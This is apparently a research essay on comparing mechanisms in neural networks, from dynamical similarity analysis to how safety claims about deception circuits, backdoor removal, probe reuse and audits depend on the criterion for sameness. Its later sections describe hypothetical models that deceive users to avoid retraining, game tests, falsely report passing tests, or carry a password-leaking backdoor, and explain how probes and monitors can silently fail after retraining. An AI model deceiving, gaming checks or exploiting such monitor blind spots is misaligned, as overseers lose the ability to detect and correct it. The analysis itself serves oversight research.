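A matrix can describe only linear change, and neural networks are nonlinear. But a nonlinear system can become linear if we track more quantities. For example, suppose $x$ becomes $x/2$ and $y$ becomes $y/3 + x^2$ at each step. If we also track $z = x^2$, then $z$ becomes $z/4$ and $y$ becomes $y/3 + z$, and all three rules are linear. In the second step of DSA, the earlier states serve as the extra quantities.

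Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 recurrent networks on a memory task. Each of three channels occasionally receives a pulse of −1 or 1, and the network has to keep reporting the latest pulse on every channel. The networks varied in architecture, activation function, learning rate and random seed. When the researchers compared the shapes traced by the networks' activity, the networks clustered by architecture. When they compared the networks' dynamics using Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), the distances between networks were close to zero, and a classifier could hardly distinguish the architectures.

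This is good evidence that DSA can detect similar dynamics despite differences in geometry. It is weaker evidence that networks converge on one process when a task allows several, because any network that performs this task has to store eight different combinations of pulses, so the behaviour alone largely determines the dynamics.

They also tested the opposite case, with three systems that make decisions by accumulating evidence. One has two stable states, one has a continuous line of stable states, and one has a single stable state that it always returns to. They chose inputs to make the average activity of all three look the same. DSA still separated the systems, because it used how each one responded to noise on individual trials.

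*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes a general pattern in which networks trained on the same task have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points, which are states that a network stays in once it reaches them. There are exceptions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalised networks for resembling a standard solution, and these networks solved the task by oscillating instead of relying on nearly stable fixed points. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) found a range of solutions without such a penalty, and only some of them represented numbers by the timing of an oscillation. Training on some tasks seems to tend towards one process, but the task does not guarantee it.

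### Does a small distance mean the same process?

Godara and colleagues argue that DSA is not a valid test of conjugacy, because matching the matrices by rotation is neither necessary nor sufficient for two systems to be conjugate.

It isn't necessary because many valid relabellings don't correspond to rotations. The two leaky memories, for example, have the one-dimensional matrices 0.5 and 0.25. Rotations and reflections change neither number, so the DSA distance is 0.25 even though the systems are conjugate. In their own experiment, Godara and colleagues took ten versions of the logistic map, $f_k(x) = kx(1-x)$, which settles to a fixed value for some $k$ and behaves chaotically for others. They made a copy of each in distorted coordinates. A measure that respects conjugacy should give nearly the same distances between systems whether or not one of them is distorted. With DSA, the correlation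 between the two sets of distances fell below 0.5 as the distortion increased.

Two systems whose linear descriptions are equivalent up to a rotation aren't necessarily conjugate, because a rotation can match two matrices without matching any states. For example, consider two systems of endless random sequences that move along by one place at each step, one using two symbols and the other using three. Their complete linear descriptions are equivalent up to a rotation. But the first system has two sequences that stay the same after a step (all zeros and all ones), while the second has three. A conjugacy would preserve the number of such sequences, so none exists.

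Ostrow and colleagues had already suggested replacing rotations with arbitrary invertible matrices when only conjugacy matters. This would allow stretched coordinates, but the search could still find matches that no relabelling of states could produce. Godara and colleagues therefore propose conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA). It starts with candidate maps between states, works out how each would change the measurements, and scores only those changes. CSA's correlation remained close to 1 for the distorted logistic maps.

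The researchers gave CSA a family of maps that contained the right one, which was an important advantage in these experiments. They acknowledge this and present the experiments as a demonstration of the mathematical point. With two trained networks, someone would have to choose the family, which raises the same difficulty as choosing alignment maps for causal abstraction. Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, take a more flexible approach by learning a nonlinear change of coordinates that aligns the two systems' trajectories.

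We think DSA's suitability depends on what a researcher wants to compare. Its failure to match the two leaky memories is an error if the aim is to detect conjugacy, but a researcher studying how long a network retains information would want to distinguish the two. Godara and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers choose a measure to suit the kind of equivalence they are claiming. Researchers still use DSA to compare models across seeds, for example in *Pixels over Symbols* (2026), and *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) presents a version that takes less compute and also aims to estimate conjugacy.

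Another limitation is that DSA treats a system as if it ran by itself, although most networks respond to a stream of inputs. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *InputDSA*, describe an extension that fits two matrices,

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the input, $A$ describes how the state changes without it, and $B$ describes what the input adds. The parity example shows why this matters. When the next bit is 0, the running parity and the counter both stay as they are, so the entire difference between them is in how they respond to a 1.

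Huang and Rajan started with 15 simulated flies, each controlled by a recurrent network trained separately to find the source of an odour in the wind. They applied the method to the five most successful flies and to five that failed at the task. The two groups differed in how inputs affected their networks' states, but not significantly in how those states evolved otherwise. With only five networks in each group, the lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out a modest one.

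### Layers and written reasoning

A recurrent network applies the same rule at every step, but each layer of a transformer has its own weights. To compare two transformers, we could allow a different map at each layer and require

$$h_{\ell+1}(f_\ell(x)) = g_\ell(h_\ell(x)),$$

where $f_\ell$ and $g_\ell$ are the rules for layer $\ell$ in the two models.

This condition is too easy to meet. Suppose the two models have the same depth and behaviour, start from the same encoding of the input, and have invertible layers. We can let $h_0$ be the identity map and define each later map as $h_{\ell+1} = g_\ell \circ h_\ell \circ f_\ell^{-1}$, which undoes the first model's layer, applies the previous map, and runs the second model's layer. The condition then holds at every layer, whatever the layers do. Run-level identity would again amount to behavioural identity, as structural identity did when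 we allowed every alignment map. We could avoid this by requiring one rotation to work at every layer, which is reasonable because all the layers read from and write to one residual stream. Models of different depths would also need a rule for which layers to pair.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the mechanism of a computation extended over time may be best described as a trajectory through a space of states. This description fits a language model writing out its reasoning better than it fits a single pass through the model's layers, because the model applies the same weights again for each new token. The written steps are part of the process. On the parity problem, a model that writes the running parity, "1, 0, 0, 1", differs visibly from one that writes the running count, "1, 2, 2, 3". But two models can write the same text through different processes, since a model could count internally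 and write down only whether each count is odd.

### One mechanism for every input?

Run-level identity can produce far too many mechanisms. If two runs have the same mechanism only when they pass through the same states, the running-parity system has 16 mechanisms for four-bit strings. Each string produces a different sequence of parities, because the parity changes exactly when the next bit is 1. Yet one short rule produces all 16 sequences. Philosophers who use "mechanism" for causal sequences would call these sequences 16 tokens and would still need to say what makes them one type.

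The obvious reply is to compare rules instead of individual runs, as conjugacy does by requiring $h$ to work for every state and every input. All 16 sequences then belong to one process, and the counter's sequences belong to another.

Conjugacy works well as a test of identity for a system with one simple rule. A language model's rule includes everything in its weights, so two models that handle 99% of prompts alike and the rest differently are not conjugate. Researchers can compare the models on a narrower set of inputs, such as prompts for indirect object identification (IOI), but they then have to decide which inputs belong together. IOI looked like one task or two depending on how we sorted the sentences.

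Interventions give a partial answer. Flipping the running parity after the second bit reverses the final answer for all 16 strings, which is a good reason to group those runs together. In the counter, adding 1 after the second bit always reverses the final answer, and adding 2 never does. If the same intervention had different effects on two groups of inputs, that would be some reason to think the system handled them by different mechanisms.

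One could also accept the splitting, because explaining why a model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt means describing the sequence of states in that one run. But a difference between two such descriptions is not evidence that the model has two mechanisms.

### Replacing every head

Philosophers ask whether the ship of Theseus is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, one at a time. The same question applies to a circuit during training. Suppose other heads gradually take over the role of every head in the circuit, while the algorithm stays the same. Component identity implies that the original mechanism is gone, while the shared-algorithm criterion implies that the type of mechanism is unchanged. Neither settles whether it is the same token, meaning the same individual mechanism, because the replacement could be a new mechanism of the same type.

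Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found a partial version of this case. They studied circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 became a Name Mover Head after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which predicts the next item in a series (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), lost that behaviour towards the end of training, as a head in another layer began to show more of it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly stable throughout.

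To check whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues first worked out the IOI circuit at the end of training. It has the same three main steps as the circuit in GPT-2 small. Induction heads help detect the repeated name, and copy suppression heads lower its score. At each checkpoint, the researchers identified the heads that fit each description at that point and measured how much of the relevant effect passed through them. For example, they divided the effect of ablating the S-Inhibition Heads' input to the Name Mover Heads by the effect of ablating all inputs to the Name Mover Heads.

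The resulting proportions were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They changed little after the circuit formed, even when individual heads changed roles. This held in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although Tigges and colleagues tested only about a third of the available checkpoints for the larger models.

This is good evidence that the main steps of the algorithm outlasted some of the heads that carried them out. It is not a complete ship of Theseus, because only some heads were replaced. With a proportion of 50%, the model may also reach the answer by another route, which could have changed without affecting the result much. Tigges and colleagues caution that the tasks were simple and all the models came from one family, and that harder tasks might allow more varied algorithms.

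Whether the algorithm is stable also depends on how we describe it. The 160-million-parameter model's circuit has no Duplicate Token Heads, although the larger models' circuits do. If we describe the relevant step as "detect the repeated name", all the models share the algorithm, because induction heads can do this step alone. But if the description includes the kind of head, the smallest model's algorithm is different.

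Tigges and colleagues compared the components in each circuit with those in circuits from earlier checkpoints, and found that circuits in larger models were usually more stable. But in a task about choosing "he" or "she", the components changed substantially even late in training.

### When and where heads emerge

Mechanisms in separately trained models have no history in common, but their histories can be alike. Trott tested this for heads that attend to the previous token, using nine random seeds of Pythia models in each of four sizes, with 14 million, 70 million, 160 million and 410 million parameters. He ran all 36 models on sentences from ten English stories at 16 checkpoints. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, he scored each head by

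$$R = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A(i, i-1),$$

where $A(i, i-1)$ is the proportion of token $i$'s attention that goes to the token before it. He then plotted the highest score of any head in each model against the training step.

Strong attention to the previous token appeared at around 1,000 steps in all four sizes, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores. The average correlation between two models' trajectories was 0.99 when they were the same size and 0.95 when they were not. Larger models consistently started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher peaks.

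The heads' positions varied more. In the smallest models, the strongest heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers, but little consistency otherwise.

The correlations make the histories look more alike than the experiment can establish. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps, so most of each trajectory covers the period before the heads had fully formed, when the scores were low in every model. Any two curves that stay low for most checkpoints and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. It would help to correlate these trajectories with those of a different kind of head that forms at a similar time.

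Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions, which he acknowledges as a key limitation. Two heads could both attend to the previous token but copy different information from it. Because each trajectory follows the highest score at each checkpoint, the head responsible could also change between checkpoints without the trajectory showing it. The experiment shows that models acquire this kind of attention on a similar schedule, but not whether a particular head persists.

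### Training a model to do something else

A mechanism may be most likely to change when the model is trained to do something different. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied a drastic change of this kind. An autoregressive model predicts each token from the tokens before it. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, using the text on both sides. Developers can make a diffusion model by continuing to train an autoregressive one, which takes less compute than training from scratch.

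Kong and colleagues compared two such pairs, Qwen2.5 with its descendant Dream and LLaMA-2 with its descendant DiffuLLaMA. Each model has about 7 billion parameters. Two of their tasks, IOI and "greater than", depend mainly on earlier text. In "greater than", the model completes the year a war ended, which must be later than the year it began. The other two tasks depend on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and in semantic infilling, it supplies a missing phrase in the middle of a passage.

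For each task, they selected 500 examples that both models in a pair got right and kept the 1,000 edges that seemed to matter most in each model. They measured the overlap between the two sets using Jaccard similarity and calculated the average layer at which the important computation took place.

| Task | Qwen to Dream: overlap | Qwen to Dream: average layer | LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA: overlap | LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA: average layer |
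|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.193 | 17.5 to 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 to 19.8 |
| Greater than | 0.290 | 18.7 to 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 to 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 16.5 to 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 to 5.3 |
| Semantic infilling | 0.225 | 13.7 to 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 to 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that diffusion training reorganises the inherited mechanism more when a task depends on the whole sequence than when it depends on earlier text. The change in depth supports this well. In both pairs, the computation for Countdown and semantic infilling moved earlier by about ten layers or more, and this pattern held when the researchers kept as few as 50 edges.

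The overlap scores support the conclusion less clearly. In the Qwen pair, semantic infilling has a higher overlap than IOI, although it is supposed to show more reorganisation. Low overlap is also hard to interpret without knowing how much two searches on the same model would agree. An ablation gives better evidence that the overlap for IOI is meaningful. Removing the edges shared by Qwen and Dream reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while removing an equal number of random unshared edges left it at about 92%.

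None of this establishes that the algorithm changed. A model could carry out the same steps in earlier layers, and Kong and colleagues stress that their sets of edges are not complete circuits. They did find that important components were less specialised in the diffusion models. During IOI, for example, a few components in Qwen and LLaMA strongly favoured names, while the preference was weaker in the diffusion models. This suggests that the computation is spread out differently, but they treat the measurement as a diagnostic rather than as proof of what each component does.

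The comparison also covers only examples that both models solved, which for Countdown was about 20% of the total. Dream solved 48% of the Countdown problems and Qwen solved 24%, so whatever enabled Dream to solve the extra problems may not appear in the results. Finally, the training data and the way the model produces text changed along with the training objective, so we can't attribute the differences to the objective alone.

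### What a shared history adds

Shared history is neither necessary nor sufficient for two mechanisms to perform the same computation. This is a problem for the proposal that mechanisms are the same when they have the same history or when one developed continuously from the other, although that proposal would give a simple answer to the ship of Theseus.

A continuous training history is not sufficient for the mechanism to stay the same, because training can turn one computation into another by small steps. If we take a network that adds two numbers and train it until it multiplies them instead, the final network has a continuous history back to the adder, but it no longer adds. A shared training recipe is not sufficient either. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that when models are close to acquiring an ability, random variation between runs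 can lead them to generalise in different ways, by different internal mechanisms.

A shared training history is not necessary for two mechanisms to be the same, because two networks could have the same weights and different pasts. If someone wrote down a trained network's weights by hand, the resulting network would respond to every input and every intervention exactly as the trained one does. The hand-built curve detector in InceptionV1 is a less extreme case, since its designer reproduced the organisation of a trained circuit without training.

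Copies also pose a problem for continuity. Suppose a developer copies a checkpoint and trains the two copies on different data. Each copy's refusal mechanism developed continuously from the one in the checkpoint. If continuity were enough to make both mechanisms the same token as the original, they would also be the same token as each other. But the developer can ablate the mechanism in one copy without affecting the other. It seems better to say that the two mechanisms have a common ancestor, as a bat's wing and a human arm do, and to leave open whether they still work in the same way.

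How a mechanism responds to further training depends on the network's current weights, the state of the training algorithm and the data still to come. If two networks match in all of these, they will develop in the same way, whatever their histories. A defender of the historical view could reply that history matters because it helps us predict this response, but history can be good evidence about a mechanism without being part of what makes it the mechanism it is. That evidence is useful when we can't work out the consequences of the current weights, which is nearly always the case for a large model. For example, Biderman and colleagues report that a model's intermediate checkpoints predict what it will finally memorise better than smaller, fully trained models do.

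We think history has a more limited role in deciding whether a token has persisted. One reasonable rule is that a mechanism persists between two checkpoints if the later mechanism developed from the earlier one without copying, and every checkpoint in between contains a mechanism of the same type. The type must be defined by a fixed description, such as the three steps of the IOI circuit. If each checkpoint only had to resemble the one before, an adder could gradually become a multiplier and still count as the same mechanism. Under this rule, a mechanism can survive the replacement of all its heads if the description doesn't mention particular heads.

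Instead of measuring each checkpoint separately, researchers could test such a claim more directly by inserting the output of the S-Inhibition Heads from an early checkpoint into the same model at a later one. If the later checkpoint's Name Mover Heads then attended less to the repeated name, this would show that they can still use the earlier signal. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have kept the algorithm but changed the directions in which it stores the signal.

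## Which criterion each kind of safety claim needs

A developer might claim that its model has no mechanism for deceiving users, that retraining removed a backdoor, or that a monitor built for one checkpoint still works on the next. These claims all depend on whether something inside a network is the same or different, but the relevant kind of sameness varies. An auditor who uses the wrong criterion can miss a real danger or difference (false reassurance) or report one that doesn't exist (a false alarm). The table matches five safety claims with the criterion we think each one needs.

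| Claim | Criterion it needs | What a wrong criterion can cause | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a harmful mechanism | A type defined by what it does, covering every realisation | Component identity: false reassurance if other heads do the harmful work. "Has features for deception": false alarm | A broad search, with its detection rate measured on planted mechanisms |
| Retraining removed the mechanism rather than hiding it | The same broad type, applied to both checkpoints | Component or literal subspace identity: false reassurance if the mechanism has moved | Transplant old activations; compare relearning speed with a model that never had the mechanism |
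| A probe built on one checkpoint works on the next | Literal subspace identity, including signal strength | Subspace identity after alignment, or a shared algorithm: false reassurance if the direction has rotated | Run the unchanged probe on labelled examples from the new checkpoint |
| An audited model and a deployed model work alike in some respect | Structural identity at a level of detail fixed in advance | Behavioural identity: false reassurance. Component identity: false alarm | Make matching interventions in both models, on inputs like those in deployment |
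| This mechanism caused that incident | Process identity for a single run | Sameness of type: false alarm about a mechanism that the model has but didn't use in that run | Replay the run with the mechanism disabled |

### Claims of absence

Suppose a team knows of a deception circuit in one model, looks for it in a second model and doesn't find it. It would be a mistake to conclude that the second model has no mechanism for deception:

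1. A claim that a model lacks a harmful mechanism is about a type, such as any mechanism that makes the model deceive its users to avoid retraining.
2. The model has a mechanism of that type if it contains any realisation of it, whatever the heads, directions or intermediate steps.
3. One type can have many realisations.
4. Failing to find one circuit rules out at most one realisation, or a group of similar ones.
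5. So the model may contain another realisation, and the missing circuit does not establish that the mechanism is absent.

To claim that a mechanism is absent is to claim that the model contains none of its realisations, but the team has found only that the model lacks one particular realisation.

One could reject the second premise by defining the mechanism as that particular circuit. The claim that the mechanism is absent would then be true, but it would no longer reassure anyone worried about deception.

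The third premise is easier to dispute, because training might produce only a few realisations of each mechanism. The smallest sets of heads that He and colleagues found for IOI give this some support. In all five models that differ only in their seeds, the set is one head in layer 8 and one in a later layer, which is layer 10 in four of the models and layer 9 in the fifth. But in OpenAI's GPT-2 small, the set is two heads in layer 8 and one in layer 7, so even for IOI a search based on one model's circuit could miss another's. Deception is also a much broader type than IOI, so we expect it to have more realisations.

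A failed search still provides some evidence. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports finding no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computations. Suppose the team started with a 10% probability that the model has such a circuit, thought it equally likely to be anywhere, and would certainly recognise it. The probability after the search is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9} \approx 7.2\%.$$

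Examining 95% of the computations would reduce it to about 0.6%. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state their coverage, for example by saying that they found no deception circuit among the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores. This is good advice, but nobody knows how to measure coverage of all possible realisations.

A team could train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations, instead of searching for a circuit. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that if a probe gives different readings in two situations, the model represents them differently, but matching readings show that the representations are the same only if the probe preserves everything in the representation. For example, a probe that reads only the first coordinate can't distinguish (1, 0) from (1, 5). A linear probe reduces thousands of coordinates to one number, so it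 is much better at detecting a distinction than at ruling one out.

The same problem applies to a sparse replacement network, which researchers train to imitate a model that is harder to analyse. Barez and colleagues point out that the two networks can produce the same output by different algorithms, so the original may contain a deception circuit even if the replacement does not.

The opposite mistake is to count too much as a harmful mechanism. *White-Box Interpretability*, a digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "rootkit/backdoor". A model could need such features to understand a security report or the plot of a novel. Finding them shows that the model represents these concepts, but not that it has a mechanism for acting on them.

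Researchers could estimate how informative a failed search is by training the harmful behaviour into copies of the model by several methods and measuring how often the search finds the resulting mechanism. A negative result for the original model is fairly informative if the search finds 19 of 20 planted mechanisms, but means little if it finds only six. However, planted mechanisms may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training, so this test could overestimate how reliable the search is.

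### The cost of certifying a difference

He and colleagues calculated how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. The important quantity is the information distance $D^*$, the average evidence that one trial provides against the closest mechanism that would make the claim false. If $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of endorsing a false claim, a procedure that is sure to endorse a true one needs on average at least

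$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. If $D^*$ is zero, no amount of data is enough.

They tested the theory on their 30 parity networks and six GPT-2 models, where they could calculate the correct answers. They evaluated every set of the six hidden units in the parity networks, and all $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ subsets of the 14 attention heads with the largest individual effects in the GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 small, the best single head transferred the donor's answer 7% of the time, the best pair 47% and the best three heads 90.5%. In the seed models, the best pairs succeeded between 90.5% and 97.5% of the time. GPT-2 small therefore needs three heads to reach the 90% threshold and the seed models need at most two, although the models are about equally accurate.

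The cost of certifying such a count depends on how close the best set is to the threshold. If a set succeeds with probability $\tau + \Delta$ and the threshold is $\tau$, then for small $\Delta$

$$D^* \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{2\tau(1-\tau)},$$

so halving the gap makes the claim about four times as expensive. With $\tau = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the minimum is about 5,200 interventions for a gap of one percentage point and 21,200 for half a point. The procedure that He and colleagues used needed a median of 93,916 interventions for GPT-2 small's three heads, which clear the threshold by about half a point. It needed only 391 for the seed model whose best pair clears it by 7.5 points.

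Showing that no set of components works takes more interventions than showing that some set does, because one successful set proves the latter. He et al. audited three Qwen2.5 models that recall the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. At the 90% threshold, the 1.5-billion-parameter model needs exactly two heads, while the models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters need exactly three. Certifying the difference between the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models required both kinds of claim. It took 132 interventions to establish that a pair is enough in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but over 332,000 to establish that no single head or pair is enough in the 3-billion-parameter model, or about two for each of its 165,600 pairs.

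That claim was also unusually easy to check because the number of pairs is finite. The same model has about 31.7 million sets of three heads and infinitely many directions in its activation space. For refusal, He and colleagues certified only existence claims. In five models, 120 to 200 interventions were enough to certify that there is a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing in more than 90% of cases where the request is harmful. With that direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4% of 572 harmful requests, compared with 65–91% before. This is strong evidence that refusal depends on that direction, but it does not rule out other mechanisms for refusal or show that the five models refuse in the same way.

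### Removed or hidden

A developer that retrains a model to eliminate a harmful mechanism has to show that that type of mechanism is absent afterwards, so the argument about absence applies again. The developer does have the advantage of a known realisation in the earlier checkpoint to compare with.

A developer who checks only the original heads may miss a mechanism that has moved. Barez and colleagues give the example of a deception circuit that is reported as completely gone even though a backup pathway has emerged since its removal. Relying on component identity can also produce a false alarm, because heads that once carried out the harmful computation may still be active after retraining but do something else.

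Behavioural tests have a similar problem. Barez and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on negative examples and pruning neurons can suppress a concept without eliminating it, so the model may later relearn it or express it under particular conditions. They describe a more targeted method called PISCES, which uses an SAE to identify the features of an unwanted concept, finds the MLP weights that write those features, and edits those weights to suppress the features. This reduces accuracy on the concept to near chance, but particular prompts may still elicit some of the ability. The method can also only target features the SAE has found.

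Two tests could help distinguish removal from hiding. The first is a transplant between checkpoints, like the one that could show whether the IOI circuit persists through training. If copying the old mechanism's output into the retrained model brings the harmful behaviour back, retraining has left at least part of the mechanism in place. A negative result is less informative, because retraining may have changed the signal's direction.

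The other test is to retrain a copy of the model briefly on examples of the harmful behaviour. If the behaviour returns after 20 training steps, but a comparable model that never had it takes 2,000 to learn it, the original model probably retained something that helps produce the behaviour. What remains could be harmless, such as general knowledge of chemistry that also helps with making explosives, so the comparison model should have the same general knowledge.

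### Probes on a new checkpoint

Whether a probe keeps working depends on the direction and strength of the signal it reads, not on the whole mechanism. Suppose a probe has weights $w = (1, 0)$ and raises an alarm when $w^\top h$ is above 0.5. If the old checkpoint represents deception as $(1, 0)$, the reading is 1 and the alarm goes off. If the next checkpoint does the same computation but represents deception as $(0, 1)$, the reading is 0 and the alarm stays silent. An analyst who aligned the two checkpoints before comparing them would find a perfect match and might wrongly conclude that the probe was safe to reuse. The alarm also fails if the direction stays the same but the signal weakens to $(0.4, 0)$.

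A probe that stops working is poor evidence that the mechanism has changed, because a rotation of the activation space is enough to break the probe. The mechanism may also have changed even if the probe still works, since the probe may be reading something that merely accompanies the mechanism.

Some of the internal monitoring described in current safety reports depends on this kind of sameness. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained the SAE for Claude Mythos Preview on a single snapshot of the model from post-training. *Section 4b* of the same digest describes a pipeline that periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and used SAE features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking. If the pipeline applied the SAE to activations from other checkpoints, it relied on the features keeping their directions and approximate strength. That is reasonable to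 assume over a short period of training, since Sweeney found that related models kept nearly all their coordinates in place, but the assumption becomes less reliable as training continues.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company added activation classifiers to detect cyber abuse in GPT-5.6, and built on its safeguard improvements for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. A developer that retrains such a classifier for each model needs only to find the relevant information somewhere in the new activations, but one that reuses the old classifier needs literal subspace identity. A safety report should therefore specify whether the developer retrained or reused the classifier.

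The best test is to run the old probe on labelled examples from the new checkpoint, without changing its weights or threshold, and measure how many harmful cases it misses. Training a new probe would not test whether the old one still works. The examples should resemble deployment inputs, because Barez and colleagues warn that SAE features may activate unreliably on inputs unlike those the features were learned from.

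### Carrying an audit over to another model

Developers often use a safety assessment of one model to argue that another is safe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. The comparison mainly covers the models' abilities and behaviour, so it doesn't require them to share circuits. Limited ability is a good reason to expect limited harm, but two equally capable models can differ in what triggers harmful behaviour. An argument that Opus 5 is safe because it works like Fable 5 would also need evidence about its mechanisms.

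Auditors need a description of the audited model that others could reproduce before they compare that model with a deployed one. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation covering the system's general logic. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examined whether circuit evidence would be stable enough for such a filing.

Mahale varied seven choices in how to search for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, including the ablation method, the evaluation metric and the rule for choosing the circuit's size. Every option came from a published implementation. A fixed program converted each circuit into a statement about which layers dominated and how spread out the circuit was. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement, and the rest yielded no circuit that met the size rule.

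Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, given by 41.1% of combinations, attributed the behaviour to a widely distributed circuit mainly in early layers. The next, given by 28.5%, attributed it to a sparse circuit mainly in late layers. Mahale proposes that evidence is fit to file only if the most common statement accounts for a large enough share of the combinations, which is 80% in even the most lenient version of the rule.

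Agreeing on one method would still leave much of the disagreement. Standardising the evaluation metric, the most influential choice, reduced the rate of disagreement to 59.4%. When Mahale compared only the dominant layers of circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. Random circuits disagreed 38.2% of the time in the same comparison, so the circuits do carry some information.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that the circuits for copying were interchangeable descriptions of one mechanism. Mahale's circuits make different errors, so Mahale rejects this interpretation for them. They were right or wrong together on about 60% of examples, which is close to chance. For example, if two circuits are each right on 70% of prompts and their errors are unrelated, they agree on $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of prompts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement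 and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015 for Mahale's circuits.

This is good evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable as explanations, but not that GPT-2 small has many IOI mechanisms. A third of the 7,561 combinations produced circuits of only ten edges, which were right barely more than half the time. Two circuits that hardly perform the task will differ in which examples they get right. The largest circuits are better evidence because they were about 95% accurate, and kappa stayed below 0.05 for them too, but they made few errors to compare. The full model makes hardly any errors on this task, so the circuits' errors mostly reflect what the search left out.

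The filings also describe the circuit by its location. The IOI circuit detects the repeated name in earlier layers and copies the other name in later ones, so a statement about either group of layers could be partly right. A filing that listed the steps of the computation might be more stable, but Mahale did not test one. The study covers one model and one task, and the rate of disagreement could differ in another model. But if two filings about the same model usually disagree, disagreement between filings for an audited model and a deployed one is almost no evidence that the models differ.

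Better searches may not solve this problem, because the wrong circuit can get a higher score on the usual measure, faithfulness. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) constructed pairs of equal-sized circuits in which the one that reproduced the model's behaviour less well had the higher faithfulness score. Some worse circuits also scored higher than a benchmark's reference circuit for a known mechanism. Restoring certain signals from the full model reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors that the researchers selected, which suggests that many of these errors arose because the score tests a circuit without its normal surroundings.

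*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for claims about minimal circuits. It calls for evidence that the circuit is sufficient, necessary and small, works on new data and outperforms a null baseline, and that the result is stable across random seeds and arbitrary tie-breaks in the search. A toy explanation of IOI passed most of the checks but failed the stability check. The checklist would improve the evidence about an audited model. To extend the audit to a deployed model, auditors would also have to specify in advance how the two models must match, then make corresponding interventions in both.

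The match will rarely be exact, because even a little fine-tuning changes most of a model's weights. An auditor therefore needs some assurance that the ignored differences can't matter much. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose adapting renormalisation, which physicists use to work out which small-scale details affect a system's large-scale behaviour. They aim to guarantee bounds on the influence of the details that an explanation discards. Such bounds would be useful for comparing models, but the paper sets out a research agenda, not a finished method.

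### Tracing an incident to a mechanism

A claim that a mechanism caused an incident is about one run of one model. Suppose an AI agent reports that a program passed all its tests when it did not. Earlier research might have found that the model has a mechanism for gaming tests, but in this run the agent could have misread the test results. If so, retraining the model not to game tests would leave the cause of the false report in place.

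Barez and colleagues illustrate causal tracing with a hypothetical backdoor that makes a model reveal an administrator's password. The researcher adds noise to the prompt's internal encoding, so that the model no longer gives the password, and then restores the normal output of one MLP at a time. The MLP that does most to bring the password back is the likely location of the association between the prompt and the password. Restoring its output helps to produce the password when the rest of the computation is noisy, but the original run may not have needed that output, because other components might have produced the password anyway.

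*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* lists this step from sufficiency to necessity among the field's common gaps between claims and evidence. A more direct test of necessity is to replay the incident with the mechanism disabled, using the same weights, inputs and random numbers. If the incident doesn't happen, the mechanism was necessary in that run. If it still happens, a backup mechanism may have taken over, so the investigator should also check whether the original mechanism was active in the original run and whether disabling both prevents the incident.

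Without the original random numbers, an investigator can only compare incident rates. Suppose the incident occurs in 40% of replays with the mechanism intact and 3% with it disabled. Per hundred replays, at most 3 of the 40 incidents would have happened with it disabled, so the mechanism was necessary for at least 37, or 92.5%. That is strong evidence about incidents of this kind, but it leaves some doubt about the original one.

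### Are prediction and control enough?

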